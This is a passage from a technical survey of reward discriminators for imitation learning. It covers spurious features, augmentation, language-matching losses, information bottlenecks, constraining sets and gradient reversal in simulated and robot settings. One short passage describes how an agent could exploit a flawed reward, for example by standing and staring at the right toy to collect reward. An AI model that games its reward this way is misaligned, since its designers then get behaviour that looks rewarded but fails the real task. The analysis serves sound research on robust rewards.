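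Cropping and translation don't change the pink patch's colour, and rotation and shearing blend colours only near its edges. If no agent recording contains #ffb3b3, a discriminator can still recognise the human episode by detecting that shade anywhere in the frame. Geometric alterations make this kind of memorising harder, because the shade has to be rare across the whole image and not just at one spot, but they don't rule it out.

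Changing the colours would deal with the patch, but it could also make the images contradict the instructions. Some of the prompts in the Playroom asked the setter to refer to objects by colour, so colour words are often part of the task. Yellow and green are only 60 degrees apart on the colour circle, so a random hue shift of that size could turn a yellow duck green and make a correct fetch look like a mistake. Changing saturation isn't safe either, because a strong enough boost would turn pink (#ffb3b3) into red, which has the same hue. Żołna and colleagues left hue unchanged, but they had more freedom with saturation because their blocks were red, green and blue, which stay distinct under moderate changes.

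Current robot policies, which have to recognise the same objects, are trained with similarly mild alterations. *GenPA* (2026) limits hue shifts to 0.04 in either direction, or about 14 degrees if the unit is the full colour circle, as is usual. It also keeps at least 92% of each side when cropping and rotates images by at most 8 degrees.

With video, one must also choose whether to alter each frame separately or all frames in the same way. If every frame gets its own random shift, a toy lying still appears to jump about, which makes it harder for a discriminator to detect a hand setting the toy down. In *An Action Is Worth One Patch* (2026), also for a robot policy, all camera views and both frames of a training sample share the same crop, rotation and colour change. This preserves the movement between frames, but also any spurious feature that depends on comparing them.

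### What augmentation did for block lifting

In the Playroom's put-it-on-the-bed test, the group always switched RandAugment on or off together with an auxiliary loss, so RandAugment's separate contribution is unknown. Żołna and colleagues did measure it, using the best reward (out of 200) in the first 12 hours of training on plain block lifting.

| Discriminator | Without augmentation | With augmentation |
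|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping | about 115 | about 165 |
| The same, with constraining sets | about 165 | about 155 |

Augmentation raised the reward of ordinary GAIL with early stopping by more than 40%. With constraining sets, which train the discriminator not to use chosen spurious features, it made little difference. The two remedies seem to fix much the same fault on this task, and either one is enough. (This doesn't hold once spare blocks are on the table.)

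The group considered augmentation necessary and used it in all their other experiments, including those with plain GAIL, so the GAIL failures they report occurred even with augmentation.

In one of these experiments, on block lifting, the gripper was a different shade in the demonstrations, which imitates the scratches and wear a real robot picks up after the demonstrations are recorded. GAIL with early stopping got noticeably worse at lifting, despite random changes to the images' brightness, contrast and saturation. With constraining sets added, the agent did better than the human demonstrators.

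Those alterations probably failed because they change the whole picture. When the image gets darker, the gripper and the table darken together, so the gripper still stands out in the same way. Noise in individual pixels largely averages out over a gripper that covers many of them. Cropping and rotation move the gripper but don't change its colour. The difference remains after every alteration in the recipe and is present in every demonstration, so the discriminator can keep using it.

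An alteration aimed at the actual difference can do better. Giammarino, Queeney and Paschalidis (2024), in *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning*, trained simulated robots from expert videos with different lighting or colours. Their discriminator doesn't receive images. It receives the output of an encoder, a network that compresses a short clip into a list of numbers. One of the encoder's training losses takes two altered versions of a clip, i and j, and asks for similar outputs:

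L = −ln [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/η) / Σ_k exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/η) ]

Here z_i is the encoder's output for version i, sim measures how closely two outputs point in the same direction, and η is a constant. The sum runs over all the other altered clips in the batch, so the encoder must also produce dissimilar outputs for different clips. Unlike the discriminator loss above, this loss directly trains the encoder to be invariant to the alterations.

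With random brightness changes, which matched the difference in lighting, the agent reached an average return of 895. Two other adversarial methods reached only 65 and 18 with the same changes, so choosing the right alteration wasn't enough. But Giammarino and colleagues' own method still depended heavily on that choice. It struggled even with an easier lighting difference when they used the full set of brightness, colour and geometric changes, or none. They say their main limitation is the need for a well-designed alteration, possibly one informed by the mismatch.

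They also found that altering the images while training the discriminator made learning unstable, which seems to contradict Żołna and colleagues. But the set-ups differ in that Giammarino and colleagues' encoder has already learned from altered images, so their discriminator may benefit less from further alterations.

Together these experiments suggest that augmentation only stops a discriminator from relying on details that the designer can vary without changing what the image means. The gripper's shade is such a detail in principle, but the designer has to think of it and find a way to recolour only the gripper. The positions of the spare blocks are harder to vary, because no crop, rotation or colour change moves the blue block while leaving the red one in place, so the scene would have to be re-rendered. When an instruction refers to a toy's colour, the designer can't vary that colour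 without also changing the instruction.

### Augmentation in recent robot reward models

*RoboReward* includes training examples whose meaning has been changed on purpose. Counterfactual relabelling pairs a successful video with an instruction it doesn't fulfil, and negative clipping cuts a successful video off before the robot has finished. Both methods also change the label, which turns recordings of success into examples of failure. Unlike ordinary augmentation, which trains a model to ignore a difference, they train it to notice one. They suit a model that has to recognise an unfinished task, because the unfinished version comes from the same recording and has the same room and lighting.

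The larger RoboReward model had a mean absolute error of 0.665 on RoboReward's accompanying benchmark, compared with 0.892 for Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model of the same size. The difference reflects all of RoboReward's training, not just the added failure examples.

*RARM* (2026) presents a reward model that estimates a robot's progress by comparing its video with a reference demonstration, and uses image alterations to test it. The test altered the video of one successful attempt in four ways: glare, a green tint, a black box over part of the picture and a change of perspective. The progress estimates stayed coherent in all four cases. Because the attempt was successful, the test can't show whether the same disturbances would make a failure look like a success.

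*How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training* (2026) tests altering the input images of the critic, a network that predicts how much reward is still to come, while a robot policy learns by reinforcement. The critic doesn't set the reward, but like a reward discriminator, it has to judge a situation from images. The experiments compared random shifts with overlays, which blend other image content into the picture, and measured success under conditions not covered in training. For one policy, π0.5, success rose from 73.9% without augmentation to 78.9% with shifts and 81.7% with overlays. For a second policy, shifts worked better than overlays and raised success from 66.0% to 76.0%. Using both together gave 75.9% and 69.0%, less than the better method alone in each case, apparently because the combination distorted the images too much.

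## Training the discriminator to match images with language

Altering the images can stop a discriminator from relying on some details, but it doesn't teach the discriminator what to rely on instead. The Playroom recordings already contain that information, because each episode includes an instruction in which a person names what matters. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* uses these instructions in an auxiliary loss, an extra training objective that shapes a network's internal representation. This *language matching loss* trains the discriminator's network to tell whether an image and an instruction come from the same episode.

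### True pairs and false pairs

For each frame, the discriminator's network combines the image and the instruction into a summary of 768 numbers. One part of the network takes the summaries from about a second of video and computes D, which sets the agent's reward. Another part, the matching head, is a small classifier that takes a single summary and computes M, the estimated probability that the image and the instruction belong together. The matching head affects the reward only indirectly, because training it also changes the shared layers that produce the summaries.

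Each training step uses a batch of human solver recordings:

1. Pair every frame with the instruction from its own episode, as a true pair (target 1).
2. Pair the same frame with the instruction from the next episode in the batch, as a false pair (target 0). The last episode borrows the instruction of the first.
3. Compute M for both pairs and compare it with the targets.
4. Adjust the matching head and the shared layers to reduce the error.

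The error is again the cross-entropy of a two-way classifier:

L_match = −(1/B) Σ_n Σ_t [ ln M(v_n,t , l_n) + ln(1 − M(v_n,t , l_n+1)) ]

B is the number of recordings in the batch, v_n,t is the frame at step t of recording n, and l_n is that recording's instruction. The Playroom group used batches of 192 recordings, each 50 steps long, which gives 9,600 true pairs and as many false ones.

In an invented batch of three, with one frame from each episode, the numbers might look like this partway through training:

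| Frame shows | Own instruction | M | Borrowed instruction | M | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White robot | Put the white robot on the bed | 0.9 | Lift the yellow duck | 0.1 | 0.21 |
| Yellow duck | Lift the yellow duck | 0.8 | Lift the blue duck | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| Blue duck | Lift the blue duck | 0.8 | Put the white robot on the bed | 0.1 | 0.33 |

The average loss is 0.56, compared with 1.39 for a head that always outputs 0.5. More than half of the 0.56 comes from one false pair, the yellow duck with the instruction to lift a blue one. This network can recognise a duck but can't reliably identify its colour, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to include colour in the summary. If M for that pair fell to 0.1, the average loss would drop to 0.29.

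The procedure needs no labels beyond the recordings themselves, and it adds little training time. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (Interactive Agents Team, 2021), which describes the same DeepMind team's next agent, reports that it slowed training by less than 1%. That agent received the latest instruction at every time step until the setter typed a new one, so every frame after the first instruction had an instruction to match.

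### Why matching favours task-relevant features

The best possible matching head follows from the same reasoning as the best possible GAIL discriminator. True pairs turn up with probability p(v, l), and false pairs with probability p(v) · p(l), because the borrowed instruction has nothing to do with the frame. So

M / (1 − M) = p(v, l) / (p(v) · p(l)) = p(l | v) / p(l)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the instruction becomes more likely once the frame is known. Suppose 2% of all instructions ask for a yellow duck, but 30% of the frames with a yellow duck in the centre come from episodes with that instruction. The ratio is then 15, and M is 0.94. If the shade of the wall is unrelated to what people ask for, the ratio is 1 and M is 0.5 for every shade.

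In GAIL, by contrast, the discriminator can use the wall's shade whenever it differs between the human and agent recordings. The matching head can't exploit this difference because every frame appears once in a true pair and once in a false pair, so the frame alone doesn't indicate whether a pair is true.

Memorisation is still possible, because a pale pink patch may identify one particular episode, and the episode determines the instruction. A large enough network could learn that the patch goes with "put the white robot on the bed". This is harder than memorising that the patch means "human", because the network has to store a pairing for each episode. The Playroom group saw the matching loss fall steadily during training, but a falling training loss doesn't rule out memorisation.

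The matching loss also doesn't remove anything from the summary. It trains the network to include information about the instruction, but the layers that compute D can still use anything else the summary contains. The group limited this by giving the adversarial loss a hundredth of the matching loss's weight.

### Why the loss uses only demonstrations

The discriminator trains on both human and agent recordings, but the group applied its matching loss only to the human ones, probably because the images in a true pair need to relate to the instruction. Human solvers usually go to the object the instruction mentions. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* notes that "Lift a red robot" predicts a red object near the centre of the picture, and "Put three balls in a row" predicts three spheres along the line of sight. An untrained agent may spend the whole episode facing a wall. If its frames counted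 as true pairs, the network would learn to match a bare wall with "lift a red robot", which would weaken the link between words and images.

The drawback is that the matching head is never trained on agent behaviour, which the discriminator has to reward. An agent may hold a toy at an odd angle or stand too close to it, and the network has to generalise from human frames to these cases.

### The object-in-view loss

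The group applied a second auxiliary loss only to the policy. Their agents also had to play the setter, who often mentions objects on the far side of a crowded room. The matching loss didn't teach the policy to recognise objects at that distance, because it was trained on solvers, who get close to them.

The *object-in-view loss* addresses this directly. At each time step, the program picks a colour and an object, such as "yellow duck", and the network predicts whether that object is in view. Half the time it is. The simulator tracks what is visible, which provides the correct answer. The network compares its output with the average of the two words' representations, and the resulting score goes into a cross-entropy loss.

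A setter agent trained by behavioural cloning with both auxiliary losses named a coloured object that was actually in the room 66% of the time, compared with 24% without the losses and 87% for people. The human score is below 100% partly because people use colour names that the automatic check doesn't recognise. The two losses were added at the same time, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

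The matching loss needs only recordings with instructions, whereas the object-in-view loss needs a list of the visible objects. The group thought that human labelling of images could replace the simulator as the source of that list. They stopped using this kind of simulator information for the 2021 agent, which they also trained without a discriminator. They used behavioural cloning and kept the matching loss, which had previously helped regularise the discriminator's reward.

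### One changed instruction

The best direct evidence that the Playroom discriminator uses the instruction is the white-robot episode, in which the reward stayed low after the opening moments once the group had changed the robot's colour in the instruction. (The paper's text gives the new colour as red, and its figure caption gives it as blue.)

This result comes from one episode and has no comparison with a discriminator trained without the matching loss, so it can't be credited to matching. The adversarial loss alone might have produced it, since early agents often handle the wrong object and people rarely do.

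The room also contained no robot of the new colour, so the instruction was impossible to carry out. In training, a setter agent wrote the instructions for some of the agent's episodes, and even when fully trained it named coloured objects correctly only 69% of the time, compared with 87% for people. Requests for missing objects were therefore probably more common in the agent's recordings. A discriminator could treat such a request as a sign that the recording came from the agent, however well the solver behaved, and would give the same low reward.

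A harder test would change the instruction to another task that is possible in the room, such as putting the white robot on a shelf that is also in view. A low reward would then be hard to attribute to a missing object. Running this test over several hundred episodes, with and without the matching loss, would show whether matching makes the reward more sensitive to instructions.

### Matching whole episodes

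There is a measured effect for a related model, the success classifier that the group trained to grade agents. It took 32 frames spread evenly from the instruction to the end of the episode and estimated the probability r that the solver had succeeded. Because most of its training episodes were successes, the group balanced each batch between successes and failures. They also added a full-episode version of the matching loss:

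L_episode = −(1/B) Σ_n [ ln r(video_n, l_n) + ln(1 − r(video_n, l_n+1)) ]

The sum includes only successful episodes, since a failed episode doesn't fit its own instruction either. Here r is the success estimate, so each swapped instruction acts as an artificial failure. In some versions of the model, a separate head did the matching. Using the whole episode also makes the comparison more informative than in the discriminator, where the matching head gets one frame at a time.

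The group called this loss crucial for the best performance and credited it with a 3.38% improvement in their validation score, which reached 76.08% for the best model. Half of that score is balanced accuracy on human episodes, and the other half comes from two earlier agents. The improvement could therefore have come mainly from human episodes, so we can't tell from the combined score whether matching helped the classifier evaluate agents.

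The finished classifier's balanced accuracy fell from 82.17% on human episodes to 62.47% on the best agent's, losing about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing. Timing is one likely cause. Human episodes stopped shortly after the solver succeeded, while agent episodes ran for a fixed length, so success often came much earlier in the video. Swapping instructions can't correct for this, because the false pairs also use human videos with the same timing. It also can't supply examples of the agent's mistakes.

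The classifier's predictions were much more accurate when averaged over many episodes. Its predicted success rates for different agents closely tracked the human ratings, with an R² of 0.923 (1 would be a perfect fit). That makes it useful for choosing between agents, where individual errors can cancel out. Reinforcement learning needs a more accurate reward, because the policy learns from scores for individual attempts and will repeat whatever the classifier overrates.

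### An object in view is not a finished task

Every frame after the instruction forms a true pair with it, including frames from before the solver acts. In an episode about putting the white robot on the bed, a frame of the robot on the floor has the same target as a frame of it on the bed. The matching loss therefore does little to train the network to represent whether the task is complete, because the network can achieve a low loss by detecting whether the right toy is in the picture.

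If the discriminator's reward inherited this weakness, an agent could accumulate reward by standing in front of the toy and looking at it, because the reward is never negative. Continued training should limit this as the staring is added to the negative examples, but that correction would come from the adversarial loss, not the matching loss.

Several designs use training pairs that show whether an instruction was completed. An early one, *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (2018), trained a reward model alongside the policy, using examples of completed instructions as positives. The reward classifier in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (2021) takes the first and current images of an episode and predicts whether the change between them satisfies the instruction. If nothing has moved, the two images are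 nearly identical, even if the toy is prominent in both.

*GHIL-Glue* (2024) trains a classifier to judge whether reaching a proposed goal image would bring a robot closer to completing its instruction. Of the false examples, 40% have the wrong instruction, 20% have the wrong goal image, and 40% are correct examples with the current and goal images swapped. A swapped example still shows the right objects in the right room, so the classifier has to work out which image comes later in the task.

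*ReWiND* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no target with an estimate of progress, R:

L = Σ_t (R(o_1:t , z) − t/T)² + Σ_t R(o_1:t^other , z)²

Here o_1:t is the video up to step t, T is its full length and z is the instruction. The target is 0.5 halfway through a matching video and 0 throughout an unrelated one. Recognising the right object is no longer enough to predict the target, because the target keeps rising while the object stays in view. The formula assumes that demonstrators make steady progress, so the target rises even when they pause.

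### Only the distinctions in the batch

Through matching, the discriminator learns only the distinctions it needs to tell one instruction from another. An instruction taken at random from another recording usually names a different object, so the discriminator can easily reject most false pairs by the object alone. If one instruction in 20 concerns a duck, a batch of 192 recordings will pair a duck episode with another duck instruction about once every two batches. Pairs that differ only in where the duck should go are rarer still, so learning to represent the destination does little to reduce the loss.

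The Playroom group's spelling correction also turned plurals into singulars, so the network received "lift the ball" and "lift the balls" as the same instruction. Verbs that describe a movement are difficult because the matching head gets a single frame, and a toy just above a table looks much the same whether the solver is lifting it or setting it down. The part of the discriminator that combines frames over time trains only on the adversarial loss.

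People also care about things they don't mention in their instructions. Somebody who asks for the duck on the bed would rather not have the lamp knocked over on the way, but an instruction that doesn't mention the lamp doesn't train the network to represent it.

Borrowing instructions at random can also label a matching pair as a mismatch, for instance when two setters ask for the same thing in different words. *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior* reports learning an effective reward despite these errors. Such mislabelling becomes more of a problem if designers deliberately pick similar instructions to make the pairs harder to classify, since a similar instruction is more likely to fit the video too.

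### Adding human judgements

The DeepMind team returned to learned rewards in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). Raters watched recordings of 364,690 episodes and marked over five million moments when the solver made progress or went wrong, judging each episode on its own. Their guidelines counted knocking over other objects as a mistake, so the marks cover some of what instructions leave out.

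The reward model estimates a utility U for each moment of an episode. If raters left only positive marks between two moments, training raises the later utility relative to the earlier one, and negative marks have the opposite effect. The agent's reward is the change in utility:

r_t = U_t+1 − U_t

Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to the final utility minus the initial utility (ignoring discounting, which makes later rewards count for less). Standing still in front of the right toy earns nothing unless U rises when it shouldn't.

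The team kept language matching as an auxiliary loss, alongside behavioural cloning, and gave both the same weight as the loss on the human marks. They also created artificial mistakes by replacing either the setter's instruction or the solver's reply with one from elsewhere in the batch, with a probability of 0.33 for each episode. Swapping replies matters because these agents also answered questions. In one example, the reward model gave correct answers a positive reward and wrong answers a negative one, with a smaller penalty for plausible wrong answers than for incoherent ones.

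An agent trained with this reward and behavioural cloning succeeded in 89% of its live interactions with people, which is 93% of the human success rate. The team found that the auxiliary losses helped the reward model. But it also learned from millions of human judgements, many of them about agents' mistakes, so the agent's success is weak evidence of how much matching contributed.

### Writing instructions that a video almost satisfies

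*RoboReward* relabels videos with instructions written for each one, rather than borrowed at random. Most public robot recordings show successes, but training the paper's reward model, which scores attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), also requires failures. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot would earn partial credit for the instruction "put the pepper on a shelf", because the robot moved the pepper, but none for "clean the pot".

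The commands come from a chain of language models. GPT-5 mini describes the video using one frame per second and plans a different way of falling short for each score from 1 to 4. Qwen3, a smaller model, then writes one command per score. Finally, GPT-5 mini checks the set and rejects it if the scores don't match the video.

The rules for writing commands address both weaknesses of random matching. Commands for scores 3 and 4 must keep the original target object, so recognising the object isn't enough to tell them from the true command. No command may describe something that was already true when the video began, so the starting scene can't pass as an achievement. The main risk is that the language models misread a video and attach the wrong score. People verified every example in the test set, but the training examples passed only the automatic check.

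The clipped videos in *RoboReward* end at early, middle and late points. The full collection, which also includes real robot attempts scored by people, has 54,135 examples, 45,072 of them for training. *RoboReward* tests this mixture by training its smaller model on different parts of it and measuring the average error on the five-point scale.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, real attempts only |
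|---|---|---|
| None (the general model it started from) | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Successes and real attempts | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, with relabelled commands | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, with relabelled commands and clipped videos | 0.845 | 0.806 |

Training without artificial failures made the model worse on the benchmark overall than it was before training. Every demonstration in that mixture had a score of 5, so the model could fit them without checking the video against the command. Relabelling commands recovered most of the loss, but the model was still slightly worse than before training. It improved only when the training data included clipped videos. This fits the weakness of language matching, since a model can reject a wrong command without learning to recognise an unfinished task.

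The benchmark also contains relabelled and clipped examples, which favours a model trained on the same kinds. On real attempts, the three trained models did about equally well, so the artificial failures made little difference there. But all three had already trained on real failures from the same type of robot. The makers argue that artificial failures are valuable for the many other robots and scenes that lack real failure data. A test on real failures from those robots would show whether they are right.

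## Restricting which features the discriminator may use

Language matching adds information about the instruction to the discriminator's representation, but the layers that compute the reward can still use anything else in the image. Another approach is to restrict what those layers can use. Some restrictions don't depend on the task, while others require the designer to supply recordings that show what is irrelevant.

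### A noisy channel inside the discriminator

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limit how much information about an observation reaches the discriminator's final layer. An encoder turns each observation s into a code z of 128 numbers. For each number, it chooses a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the program draws the number at random from that bell curve. A single linear unit then computes D from the code. Training minimises the usual GAIL loss L(D), computed from the code instead of the observation, under one constraint:

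I(s; z) ≤ I_c

I(s; z) is the mutual information between observation and code, meaning how much the code reveals about the observation. It is hard to compute, so Peng and colleagues constrain an upper bound instead. The bound measures how far the code's distribution is from pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each number in the code contributes

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

which is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1 whatever the image shows. A weight β enforces the limit by rising when the average total exceeds I_c and falling when it doesn't:

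L(D) + β · (KL − I_c), with β ← max(0, β + α · (KL − I_c))

Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes 1 bit of information. Peng and colleagues set I_c to 0.5 nats, or about 0.72 bits, so the discriminator can't be perfect.

If the encoder uses only one of its 128 numbers and leaves σ at 1, the limit allows a mean of +1 for human frames and −1 for agent frames. The two bell curves overlap so much that the best threshold sorts only 84% of frames correctly. Peng and colleagues compute the reward from the mean of the code, without the noise, so an agent frame earns 0.13 and a human-looking one 2.13. But a reward of 0.13 on every agent frame would teach the agent no more than zero would, so the bottleneck helps only if the code also reflects what the agent is doing.

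The constraint does not ensure this, because the encoder keeps whatever best separates the two classes. In the earlier example of the lifted block and the shadow, when the agent has the block in the air in 10% of its frames, the block gives 0.62 bits of information about who made a recording and the shadow gives 0.03. When the agent has the block in the air in 90% of its frames, the block gives less than 0.01 bits and the shadow still gives 0.03. With a tight enough limit, the encoder would then keep the shadow and drop the block.

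The limit also applies only to what the encoder puts in the code, not to what it computes. A large encoder could work out whether the blocks lie in one of the 100 demonstrated layouts and pass on only that answer, which takes up no more room in the code than recording whether the red block is in the air.

Even so, the bottleneck made imitation much more accurate. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to copy five skills, including running and a backflip, each from a single motion-capture clip. The average error in the joint angles was 0.83 radians with GAIL and 0.33 with the bottleneck, compared with 0.20 for a hand-written reward. Adding noise without limiting the information only reduced the error to between 0.66 and 0.69, because the network can learn a code that the noise barely affects.

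Peng and colleagues also used a video of 64 by 64 pixels to train the humanoid to run. GAIL failed, as did a reward that compared images pixel by pixel, but the agent with the bottleneck learned to run. Its discriminator responded mainly to coherent patches around the character, while the responses of GAIL's discriminator were less structured. This is the best evidence that a general limit on information can direct a visual discriminator towards behaviour. However, the scenes were synthetic, and Peng and colleagues did not add a spurious feature to test whether the discriminator would ignore it.

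In another experiment, they learned a reward in one maze, froze it, and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. In the harder of two mazes, an expert scored 153, while a policy trained on the reward from AIRL, an adversarial method designed to produce reusable rewards, scored about zero. Adding the bottleneck to AIRL raised the average to 74, though results varied widely between runs. In the simpler maze, adding it to a GAIL discriminator lowered the transferred policy's score from −25 to −66. So a bottleneck can make a reward more reusable, but not with every kind of discriminator.

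### Limits on how sharply the output can change

A *gradient penalty* discourages the discriminator from changing its output steeply when the image changes a little. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, add this term to the loss:

λ · E[(‖∇D(x)‖ − 1)²], where x = ε · x_real + (1 − ε) · x_generated

The program draws ε at random between 0 and 1, so x is a blend of a real and a generated image, and the penalty pulls the slope there towards 1. They used λ = 10 throughout. (Their discriminator can output any number, not just values between 0 and 1.)

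*Spectral normalisation* limits the discriminator's slope at every input. In *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018) divide each layer's weight matrix W by σ(W), the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. No layer can then magnify the difference between two inputs. With the usual activation functions, the whole network cannot magnify it either, up to the point where its output is converted to a probability.

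Neither method selects features. Miyato and colleagues wanted their discriminator to use as many features as possible, and they criticise an earlier normalisation method because it can leave the discriminator relying on only a few.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, found that GAIL agents learning from stored experience needed a smooth reward to perform well. They argue that sharp variations in the reward can compound because the agent estimates future reward from its estimates for later states.

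*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) tested the idea on a much larger scale, with over 500,000 agents on ten control tasks. Spectral normalisation was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties came close, but so did dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning. Blondé and colleagues reply that dropout and weight decay also make a network smoother, though less directly. On the four easiest tasks, agents did very well without any regulariser.

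Orsini and colleagues found that regularisation mattered more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained agent. They take this as a sign that human habits are easier to overfit, although they had human data for only two tasks. None of their discriminators received images. Spectral normalisation is still used. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, a 2025 paper on planning from demonstrations, reports that it appeared to improve stability and performance.

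With images, a limit on the slope can favour the wrong feature because it lets the discriminator's output change more when the pixels change more. For example, lifting a small block might change 50 pixels of a 48-by-48 image by 0.5 in each colour channel, on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a distance of about 6.1 between the two images. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 gives a distance of 8.3. If the slope can't exceed 1, the output can change more for the brighter picture than for the lifted block.

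Żołna and colleagues tried spectral normalisation on their robot arms. GAIL performed slightly better with it but still failed when spare blocks were on the table. They argue that no unstructured limit on the discriminator can solve this problem, because it would either hide every block's position, including the red block's, or leave the spare blocks' positions available.

### Two features that always occur together

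A small example makes the objection from causality precise. Suppose the demonstrators' gripper is dark, the agent's is light, and the discriminator receives only the last frame of each recording. Demonstrators always finish with the red block in the air, and the agent has never lifted it.

| Gripper | Red block | Source of such frames | D based on the shade | D based on the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
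| Dark | In the air | Demonstrations | High | High |
| Light | On the table | The agent so far | Low | Low |
| Light | In the air | The agent, if it succeeds | Low | High |
| Dark | On the table | Failures with the demonstrators' gripper | High | Low |

The training data contain only the first two combinations, for which the two discriminators' outputs match. The discriminators therefore have the same loss, and collecting more recordings of the same kind won't change that. But their outputs differ for a successful agent, the case that matters most for the reward.

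A general limit may still favour one feature, for example because shade is easier to compute than height, but this preference doesn't depend on which feature the task is about. Two of the four combinations of these features are missing, so the data do not *identify* the right discriminator in the causal sense.

GAIL collects new data as the agent learns, but it labels a frame of the agent's first lift as a negative example. That label fits the discriminator based on the gripper's shade and contradicts the one based on the block. Training on whole recordings also favours the shade, because demonstrations begin with a dark gripper and the block on the table, and those frames count as positive examples.

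The argument holds strictly only when two features coincide perfectly and systematically. The layouts of the spare blocks coincided with the demonstrations because there were only 100 demonstrations, so a discriminator less able to memorise might have coped better. Żołna and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave a small trainable classifier the output of a fixed image network with random weights. With early stopping, this discriminator produced agents that beat behavioural cloning despite the spare blocks, whereas ordinary GAIL did not. Constraining sets still did clearly better. General limits on the discriminator can therefore reduce memorisation, but they offer no principled defence against a systematic difference such as the gripper's shade.

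### Constraining sets

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (TRAIL) uses examples to identify irrelevant features. The designer collects one set of frames from the demonstrations and another from the agent, chosen so that only spurious features distinguish them. If the discriminator can tell the two sets apart, it must be using those features, and training makes it unlearn them.

Żołna and colleagues normally build the sets from the first 10 frames of each episode, when neither the demonstrator nor the agent has done much. They can also run a random policy in both set-ups, which records the differences in appearance without any purposeful behaviour. Using early frames requires no extra recordings, whereas running a random policy requires access to the demonstrators' equipment. On a task that combined spare blocks with a different gripper shade, the two methods did about equally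 well and GAIL learned nothing.

At each step, the program measures the discriminator's accuracy on a balanced batch from the constraining sets:

accuracy = ½ · (share of demonstration frames with D ≥ ½) + ½ · (share of agent frames with D < ½)

It then minimises

L_TRAIL = L(D; ordinary frames) − 1[accuracy ≥ ½] · L(D; constraining frames)

L is the cross-entropy loss used in GAIL. The bracketed term equals 1 when the accuracy is at least one half and 0 otherwise. The minus sign reverses the training objective on the constraining frames, so training makes the discriminator worse at classifying them.

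Suppose D is 0.9 on an early frame from a demonstration and 0.2 on one from an agent. The loss on the pair is 0.33, and the reversed term pushes it up. If D moves to 0.5 on both frames, the loss is 1.39 and the discriminator no longer distinguishes them. Without the accuracy condition, the term would keep pushing the loss up. D could reach 0.1 on the demonstration frame and 0.9 on the agent's, for a loss of 4.6, and the discriminator would again be using the spurious feature, only in reverse. The condition prevents this by turning the term off when accuracy falls below one half.

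In the gripper example, the early frames show a dark gripper and a light one, both with the block on the table. The reversed loss penalises a discriminator that relies on the gripper's shade, because it separates these frames perfectly, but doesn't penalise one that relies on the block, because it gives both frames the same score.

The reward must also be right in later frames, which the reversed loss doesn't include. A flexible network could ignore the shade while the block is on the table and use it once the block is in the air. This doesn't seem to have happened with the spare blocks. Throughout training, the TRAIL discriminator gave similar scores to the demonstrations it had trained on and to the extra ones, unlike GAIL's.

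### How well constraining sets work

Żołna and colleagues tested TRAIL on four simulated tasks without deliberately adding spurious features. One robot arm lifted and stacked blocks, and another stacked a banana and did an insertion task. Each task had 100 human demonstrations, and the agents did not receive the demonstrators' actions or the true reward.

TRAIL reached the demonstrators' level on all four tasks. Behavioural cloning partly solved lifting and none of the others. GAIL failed, and adding early stopping improved it, but it still performed worse than TRAIL on every task. Since TRAIL also uses early stopping, the remaining difference comes from the constraining sets.

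Another comparison agent learned from the true reward, with the demonstrations in its memory, and solved only the lifting task. The true reward gives no credit for partial progress. The TRAIL discriminator seems to have provided some guidance during the task, which was probably at least as important on the harder tasks as having a correct definition of success.

The method worked well on two tasks with anywhere from 1 to 20 early frames, and performance declined gradually beyond that. The arm receives 20 commands per second, so 20 frames cover about one second. We would expect this decline if longer sets begin to include purposeful movement, because the discriminator then has to unlearn some of the behaviour it should reward.

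The designer still has to find moments when the task doesn't affect the image. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that this may be difficult or impossible if the irrelevant differences change over time. Suppose the demonstrators' lamp dims during each episode but the agent's doesn't. The early frames look alike, so they don't reveal the difference, and the discriminator can still use the lamp in later frames. Running a random policy might reveal the lamp, but not a harmless habit that demonstrators show only while doing the task, such as pausing before they let go of an object.

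The sets don't have to cover all the irrelevant differences. Żołna and colleagues expect an improvement whenever the sets cover some of them. The designer doesn't need to list the differences either, because early frames show the gripper's shade, the lighting and the positions of spare objects all at once.

### Removing information about the source

*Gradient reversal* also uses examples to show what is irrelevant, but it tries to remove that information from the discriminator's representation altogether. Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever used it in *Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2017) to learn from demonstrations filmed from another angle or with differently coloured objects. They call each set-up a domain.

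One part of their network extracts features from the image. A classifier uses the features to predict whether the behaviour is expert, and a second classifier uses them to predict the domain. Both classifiers train normally, but the program flips the sign of the domain classifier's gradient before it reaches the feature extractor. The extractor therefore learns features that help the first classifier and hinder the second. The ideal is

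minimise L_class, subject to I(features; domain) = 0

In practice, a weight λ sets the strength of the reversed gradient.

This would fail with ordinary GAIL data. If every expert recording comes from one domain and every agent recording from the other, removing information about the domain also removes information about who acted. Stadie and colleagues therefore also recorded a non-expert in the demonstrators' domain. In the gripper example, these recordings add the missing combination of a dark gripper and a block on the table, labelled as non-expert.

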